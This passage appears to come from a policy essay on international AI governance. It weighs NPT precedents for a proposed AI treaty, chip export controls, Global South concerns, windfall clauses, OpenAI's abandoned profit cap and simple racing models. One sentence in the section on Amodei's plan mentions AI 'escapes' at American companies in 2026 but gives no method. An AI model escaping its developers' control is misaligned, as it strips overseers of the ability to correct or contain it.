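The nuclear powers did worst on disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through deals between Washington and Moscow. But none of the five has given up its weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who then ran the IAEA, argued in 2004 that the world could not keep treating these weapons as immoral for some countries and acceptable for others.

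The non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to insist on disarmament in 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it forever. It was originally due to last 25 years. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the treaty and had built the bomb. Countries that had kept their promises could reasonably conclude that they would have done better by refusing to sign.

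This history suggests that an AI treaty should set deadlines for powerful countries' obligations and penalties for missing them. The MIRI draft is vague about these obligations. The preamble's phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI is weaker than the NPT's promise of help. The treaty would also last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, with the United States and China deciding when to amend the restrictions. A poorer country might prefer a treaty that expires after ten years unless a majority of members renew it, although every developer would then know when to prepare to race again.

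### Chips withheld for safety or for advantage

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traced how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI had by then narrowed to China. Critics suspect that governments use the language of safety to keep a commercial and military lead.

Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their lead in computing power. That lead could serve safety if the leader used it to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes. But a rule that protects a lead also protects the companies that hold it, including Anthropic.

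The restrictions have sometimes extended beyond China. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have let 18 allies buy advanced chips freely while capping sales to most of the world. The 18 did not include India or any country in Africa or Latin America. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

One test of whether such a rule is about safety is whether a buyer can satisfy it by taking precautions. The MIRI draft looks like a safety rule by this test, because any member that accepted monitoring could normally buy AI chips, whether or not it was an American ally. By contrast, India could not join the 18 favoured allies by opening its data centres to inspectors, though companies could apply for special permission to build there.

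### Labour, extraction and lost development

Another objection is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the people and places that the AI industry already uses. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers took home less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for an OpenAI contractor. In *Data Epistemologies, the Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* (2019), the Mexico-based scholar Paola Ricaurte argued that systems built on data extend colonial power by imposing one way of understanding the world and excluding people who do not fit it.

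A treaty that limits training compute could achieve its aim without raising anyone's wages or cleaning up a mine. Some data workers might even lose their jobs, because companies that train fewer models need fewer labels. But this is an argument for adding labour laws, which do not need the same inspectors as a compute treaty or the agreement of the same countries. Kenya could set a minimum pay rate for data work without China's agreement, though its government might fear that contractors would move to a cheaper country.

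The objection about lost development is harder to answer. A country with too few doctors or teachers may have more to gain from better AI than a rich country, and a halt lasting decades would postpone those gains. Scher and colleagues replied that existing models would remain available and that their treaty encourages narrower research, for example in medicine. This reply is fairly good for the near future, because most countries have barely begun to use existing models.

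The case for a freeze is weaker for countries that want their own AI industry. The Ethiopian-born researcher Abeba Birhane argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that imported AI often suits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign companies. A freeze could prolong that dependence. The MIRI draft also forbids countries to fund, publish or teach prohibited research, which would particularly hurt universities still training their first large group of AI researchers. Models with downloadable weights would help, since African developers could adapt them without the original company's permission, as long as they did little further training.

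### Amodei's plan to start with democracies

The second step of Amodei's plan is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on limits. The third is for those countries' governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

The objection about unequal voice applies strongly to this plan. India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia are democracies, but none has a frontier company. Almost all the companies in the second step are American, so "democratic coordination" would largely mean American companies negotiating with the American government.

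In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026), a former United Nations official, had made a similar criticism of Amodei's June essay. He noted that Amodei mentioned the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits that a coalition might choose to hand out. He thought a closed group would lack legitimacy and be unable to inspect places outside it. He also pointed out that the NPT and the IAEA included rivals from the start.

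The plan would slow frontier companies down rather than forbid anyone else to catch up, so it would do less to create a permanent divide and would delay development much less than a halt would. But it would keep the division over chips. In November Amodei described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the new incident channel. China would therefore join a safety agreement with a government that was still trying to hold it back.

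The plan also treats democracy as a rough guide to who can be trusted. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei's position, objected that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. The best-known escapes of 2026 happened at American companies, although Chinese ones may disclose less. Under a safety agreement, laboratories should probably be judged first on how carefully they work. Amodei's worry about what an authoritarian government would do with very powerful AI is still reasonable, because it concerns the use of the technology as well as accidents.

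Starting with a few leading countries has practical advantages. Martin and Kelly cited the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as agreements that began this way. But the United States and Britain negotiated the test ban with the Soviet Union, their main rival, so it is a better precedent for talking to China early than for starting with democracies.

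### What a treaty could offer

Supporters of a global limit reply that an engineered virus or an AI beyond human control would reach countries that had no part in making it, and that poor countries would be least able to protect themselves. Ryan mentioned hospitals that cannot absorb a surge of patients, weak defences against hacking, and economies that depend on a few digital platforms. He concluded that the most exposed countries should help set testing standards. Others could use the same facts to press those countries to sign any agreement they are offered.

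An invented example shows why the two conclusions differ. Suppose a treaty lowers a poor country's expected loss from catastrophe by 8, and obeying it costs the country 5 in lost growth. The country is 3 better off than with no treaty. But if the treaty works whether or not this country joins, the country gains the full 8 by staying out. To bring it in, the other members must threaten it with a loss, or offer it a benefit, of more than 5. Either method works in theory. The MIRI draft relies mainly on the threat of losing chips.

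The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, but it also gave developing countries extra years to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 its members created a fund to pay for the change, run by a committee with equal seats for developed and developing countries. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

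An AI treaty could copy much of this. It could reserve council seats for countries without frontier companies, and let them vote on inspections and on when to lift the limits. Scher and colleagues compared their two-member council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and none has a veto. The treaty could also guarantee cheap access to existing models and computing power. Giving 35 countries a vote would slow urgent decisions, so the technical body might keep the power it has in the MIRI draft to tighten limits for 30 days without approval.

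These terms would require the leading countries to give up money and some control. Poorer countries may have more bargaining power than the drafts assume, because the United States and China are competing for their business. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

### What governments asked for

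The New Delhi summit gave southern governments a good opportunity to set the agenda. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries as supporters, including the United States and China, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. They called for affordable access to AI, better internet connections, worker training, open-source applications and shared research facilities. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

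The declaration did not mention extinction, loss of human control or a limit on training, nor did it mention the pay of data workers. Omitting both counts somewhat against the claim that fear of superintelligence crowds out concern for labour. The declaration also shows a gap between southern governments, which mostly want more AI on better terms, and decolonial critics, who question whether those terms can be good while foreign companies own the technology.

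Every scheme in the declaration is optional, and the word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The charter on spreading access to AI, for example, is "voluntary and non-binding", so it gives countries without computing power no right to any. The declaration therefore has the same weakness as the companies' pledges, except that here poorer countries are relying on the promise. Its voluntary terms may also be why the United States could sign it after refusing to sign in Paris.

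At the United Nations, developing countries have pressed for institutions in which every state has a seat. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the UN and for rules that reflect developing countries' needs. The next month the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments, and scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

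The panel gives southern experts a formal role in describing the risks, and the resolution requires one of the panel's two chairs to come from a developing country. But the panel covers only non-military AI, and it can inform governments without telling them what to do. The American official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American opposition. The UN can therefore give poorer countries a vote, but it currently has no power over the leading AI companies.

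Funding has been scarce too. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a fund of up to $3 billion to help developing countries build AI skills and gain access to data and computing power. That is less than 4 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share offering.

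## Windfall clauses, profit caps and shared benefits

Guterres's fund would rely on donors, who can refuse. A windfall clause would take money from AI companies, under promises they made before the profits arrived. Supporters hope that sharing the profits would also give companies and countries less reason to race for them. Critics on the left answer that a company can give away a lot of money and still decide alone what to build and how fast.

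### How the clause works

Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI designed the best-known version and published a full report on it in 2020. In a shorter paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, defined a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely. It would then pay as people pay income tax, at a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The slices are fractions of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

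| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world product | In 2026 dollars | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and his colleagues gave the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next slice and $464 billion on the rest. The total of $488 billion is just under a tenth of its profit.

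The promise costs little when a company makes it. *The Windfall Clause* values it at about $650 million in 2019 for a company with a 1 percent chance of ever earning enough to trigger it. That is roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (The calculation seems to multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. Discounting at the paper's stated rate of 10 percent gives about $1.1 billion.) The paper compares the promise to stock options, which are cheap to grant but can later be worth billions. The low initial cost also matters legally, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could reasonably expect when they agreed to it.

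### What Nvidia would owe today

Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Four such quarters would total $261.2 billion. In April, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) forecast world product of $126.3 trillion for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts it at about $128 trillion, based on the fund's October forecasts. On the October figure, Nvidia would pay nothing on its first $128 billion of profit and 1 percent of the remaining $133.2 billion, or about $1.33 billion. Using the April figure would add less than $20 million to the payment.

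The clause would raise half of 1 percent of Nvidia's annual profit, or less than two days of the company's earnings. This is about 16 cents for each person in the world. Nvidia paid its shareholders 21 times as much in one quarter through dividends and share buybacks. An extra tax of one percentage point on the same annual profit would raise $2.6 billion, about twice as much as the clause.

Nvidia sells chips, so a clause written only for AI developers would not cover it. The developers are much further from the threshold than Nvidia is. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Even if all of that were profit, OpenAI would owe nothing.

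O'Keefe and colleagues chose a low first rate so that companies would start with small payments, which would show that the companies meant to keep the promise and test whether the arrangement worked. A low first rate is reasonable for a remedy aimed at a future in which one company earns a large part of the world's income, but it offers very little to people who object to the fortunes AI is making now.

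The schedule also applies to each company separately. Ten companies that each made profits equal to 0.1 percent of world product would owe nothing, while a single company with the same total profit would owe about $11.5 billion. An industry could take a large share of the world's income without any company in it paying much.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI has already tried something similar. Until then a nonprofit, it set up a company in March 2019 to raise money from investors. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, and expected to set lower caps for later investors (OpenAI, 2019).

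The first cap was very generous. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that OpenAI negotiated these with each investor, and quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now".

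OpenAI presented the cap as part of a wider promise. It said it would avoid a race by merging with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then received nothing. Investors signed agreements that put the company's mission ahead of their returns. But OpenAI warned in the same announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI soon loosened its caps on investors' returns. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the caps rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, enough to double them in about four years. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company and received rights to more shares.

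The OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025. Its tax filing valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 0.025 percent of its assets. American private foundations generally have to give away about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

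One year's grants are a poor guide to what the foundation will do, because it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand and its shares are hard to sell while OpenAI's stock market listing is paused.

Whether the public lost from the change depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have allowed investors and employees to take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but a 26 percent stake would be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but the stake would be worth $2.6 trillion. On these invented numbers, the stake is better for the nonprofit until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion, and much worse far above that. The foundation's rights to more shares would only partly close the gap.

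OpenAI gave its nonprofit a larger share of an ordinary success but a smaller share of a windfall, the case in which a windfall clause is supposed to matter most.

### Promises made before the money arrives

O'Keefe and colleagues were right that an early promise to share a windfall is cheap, but the promise becomes more expensive as the windfall becomes more likely, so the pressure to rewrite it grows just as it begins to matter. Anthropic similarly weakened its promise to pause as competition increased. In OpenAI's case, the pressure came partly from investors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in 2025 but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

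The people who were supposed to benefit from OpenAI's profit cap had no contract with the company and could not sue to keep the cap. They depended on the nonprofit's board and on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and had to decide whether to oppose the new structure.

The officials did preserve some powers for the foundation. Its special "Class N" share gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over safety and security decisions. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar point out that the foundation would keep these powers even if it sold all its other shares. Both belong to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations that has been pressing regulators to hold OpenAI to its charitable duties.

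OpenAI's limit on investors' profits lasted less than seven years, but the nonprofit has kept legal control of the company. That control may be weaker than it looks, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect.

A windfall clause would be harder to drop if an outside party, such as a separate charity with its own directors or a group of governments, had signed it and could veto changes. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about companies evading the clause through loopholes and creative accounting, and wanted it to include monitoring and enforcement. But OpenAI could change its profit cap without a loophole, by renegotiating it openly with the parties who had a say.

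### Whether sharing slows a race

A simple model from economics can show when giving away profits would slow a race. Two firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends *x* against a rival's *y* expects a profit of:

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

A firm should keep spending until an extra dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. That increase is *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², or *V*/(4*x*) when the firms spend the same amount. Setting it equal to 1 gives *x* = *V*/4.

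If the prize is 1,000, each firm spends 250, wins half the time and expects a profit of 250. A firm that spent 240 or 260 while its rival stayed at 250 would expect a profit of about 249.8, so neither has a reason to change.

Now suppose each firm must give away 20 percent of its net profit, meaning what is left after spending. Keeping 80 percent of a profit of 250 is still better than keeping 80 percent of 249.8, so both firms go on spending 250. A levy on net profit, at any rate *t* below 100 percent, takes money from the firms without slowing them down.

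A levy on the prize alone works differently, because the firm cannot deduct its spending. A 20 percent levy cuts a prize of 1,000 to 800 but leaves the cost of racing unchanged, so each firm now spends (1 − *t*)*V*/4, or 200.

| Arrangement | Each firm spends | The public receives | Each firm expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 20% of net profit | 250 | 100 | 200 |
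| 20% of the prize | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The firms do equally well under either levy, but the levy on the prize raises twice as much for the public because the firms no longer spend 100 trying to beat each other.

The result for net profit assumes that the loser gets back 20 percent of what it spent, but a windfall clause would pay the loser nothing. If the winner gives up 20 percent of its profit and the loser gets nothing back, each firm spends about 235, so the clause would slow the race a little. At the 0.5 percent rate Nvidia would pay, the effect would be too small to notice.

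Since 2025 American companies have been able to immediately deduct the full cost of new chips and domestic research, so the ordinary profit tax is fairly close to the levy that slows nobody down. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, would fall on sales and so act more like a levy on the prize. Anthropic included a token tax in a list of policy options in October 2025.

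The model treats all spending as racing. A real company facing a smaller prize might cut safety research before it cuts training runs. A government that used such a levy could let companies deduct only safety spending.

### When a cap matters

A cap on profits affects the race only if firms think they might reach it. In the model, where the prize is 1,000, a cap of 2,000 has no effect, while a cap of 600 reduces each firm's spending from 250 to 150.

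Companies don't know how large the prize will be, so their spending depends on what they expect. Suppose two firms both see a 90 percent chance of a prize of 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of a prize of 10,000. The average is 1,900, and each firm spends 475. A cap of 2,000 lowers the average to 1,100 and each firm's spending to 275. If both firms were sure the prize was 1,000, each would spend 250 with or without the cap.

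A profit cap would therefore most restrain companies that believe they are building something of almost unlimited value, which are the companies that most worry safety advocates. It would not restrain a company whose executives privately thought talk of superintelligence was hype.

OpenAI's original cap of 100 times an investment was probably too high to have much effect of this kind. Someone who invested at a $500 billion valuation would reach it only if the company became worth $50 trillion, about two-fifths of the world's annual output. The later single-digit caps could have applied much sooner, which gave investors a good reason to want them removed.

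Who gets the money above the cap also matters. OpenAI's excess profits would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If the nonprofit's directors believed they would spend the money well, they had as much reason to win the race as any shareholder. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge may do a great deal of good, but a founder who wants to spend the money on curing diseases will still want to earn as much of it as possible.

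### The left's objection to donation

The left's main complaint about voluntary profit-sharing is that the owners remain in charge. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits and sharing control over AI as separate goals. A company could share its profits generously without giving up any control. Its directors would still decide when to release a model, which jobs to automate and whether to sell to an army.

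The clause also gives companies some influence over how their donations are used. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the people distributing the money to be accountable and effective, but also to consider developers' interests so that developers would "feel comfortable signing on", a concession that a tax would not require.

They accepted that "taxation might be overall preferable", but argued that a clause requires persuading only a few companies, whereas a large tax reform needs a political majority, and that a clause could send money abroad. They also hoped it would start a wider discussion that included taxes. *Democratising AI* similarly describes the clause as a middle way, in case taxes prove insufficient for very large monopoly profits.

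The argument that companies are easier to persuade to make a promise than to accept a tax is weaker than it was in 2019. If they will agree only to promises that cost them almost nothing, the ease of getting their signatures is a poor reason to prefer a promise. The argument that a promise could send more money abroad is stronger. The American government could tax American companies and spend the money in Kenya, but voters would probably want most of it spent at home.

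### Taxes, public shares and worker funds

The left's alternatives would make sharing compulsory or transfer some ownership. In October 2025 Sanders's staff on the Senate's labour committee proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers, a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and seats for workers on company boards. The tax and shorter week would share the gains from automation, and the board seats would give workers some say in how companies automate.

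Public shares are more ambitious. Sanders's bill of June 2026 would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies through a $7 trillion fund. If the fund could pay out 4 percent a year, each American would receive about $820 annually. If its shares carried ordinary voting rights, the government would also have a strong say in the companies' decisions.

The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was exploring a much smaller version, in which it would give 5 percent of its shares to the American government. At a valuation of $1 trillion, which Bracy gave as the upper end for a listing, the stake would be worth $50 billion. The same 4 percent payout would come to about $6 a year for each American. A shareholder with 5 percent also rarely controls a company.

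Either stake could make the government less willing to slow AI down. If a safety rule halved OpenAI's value, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $25 billion. If a slowdown halved the value of Sanders's fund, the public would lose $3.5 trillion, and dividend recipients would notice. Supporters could reply that voters also face AI's dangers, which private investors can more easily ignore. But a fund that pays a dividend would be safer if a separate agency with no interest in the share price wrote the safety rules.

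Worker funds would transfer ownership gradually. In the 1970s, the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits every year to funds controlled by workers. If Nvidia's profits continued at their current rate, it would issue about $52 billion of shares a year, nearly 40 times the payment under the windfall clause. Nvidia would keep its cash, but its existing owners would hold a smaller part of the company.

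Meidner's plan would probably be too slow for AI. If a company's annual profits equal 10 percent of its market value, workers gain about 2 percent of the company each year and own half after roughly 35 years. AI companies' profits are much smaller relative to their market value. At 4 percent, workers would need almost 90 years to own half. Sweden introduced a far weaker version in the 1980s and abolished it within a decade, after fierce opposition from employers.

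The World Socialist Web Site advocates full public ownership. This would transfer control immediately, but a public developer could still race against a foreign one.

### Sharing with whoever falls behind

Defenders of benefit sharing can reply that these alternatives mostly share the gains within one country. They can also point out that, in the model, sharing reduces spending more when the money goes to the loser of the race. If the winner must give 20 percent of the prize to its rival, winning is worth 800 and losing is worth 200, so the firms compete over the difference of 600. Each spends 150, compared with 200 when the same 20 percent goes to the public.

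Such a deal between companies would be hard to distinguish from a cartel. Each firm would expect to keep 350, compared with 250 from racing, and the public would receive nothing. But no antitrust court can stop two countries from sharing the gains from AI, and their citizens might benefit from both the money and the slower race.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that spreading the benefits internationally "could diminish adversarial international competition". In the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence, a world your country led was worth 100 to you and a world your rival led was worth 40. Holding back was the better choice only if you were at least 57 percent sure that your rival would hold back too. If the winner shared enough to change those values to 80 and 60, 26 percent would be enough. The threshold falls because sharing reduces what you gain by rushing and greatly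 reduces what you lose if you hold back and your rival doesn't.

This is a good argument for including benefit sharing in a treaty, and countries without a frontier company have been asking for it anyway. But the argument depends on the losers believing they will be paid. A country that had just built the most powerful technology in the world would be hard to sue, and OpenAI's investors have shown how quickly a profit cap can come up for renegotiation.

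The leading countries could make the promise easier to believe by delivering part of it in advance. They could provide computing power and access to current models while the treaty was in force, or place shares in the leading companies in a trust that other countries controlled. The shares would also partly answer the left's objections if they came with voting rights.
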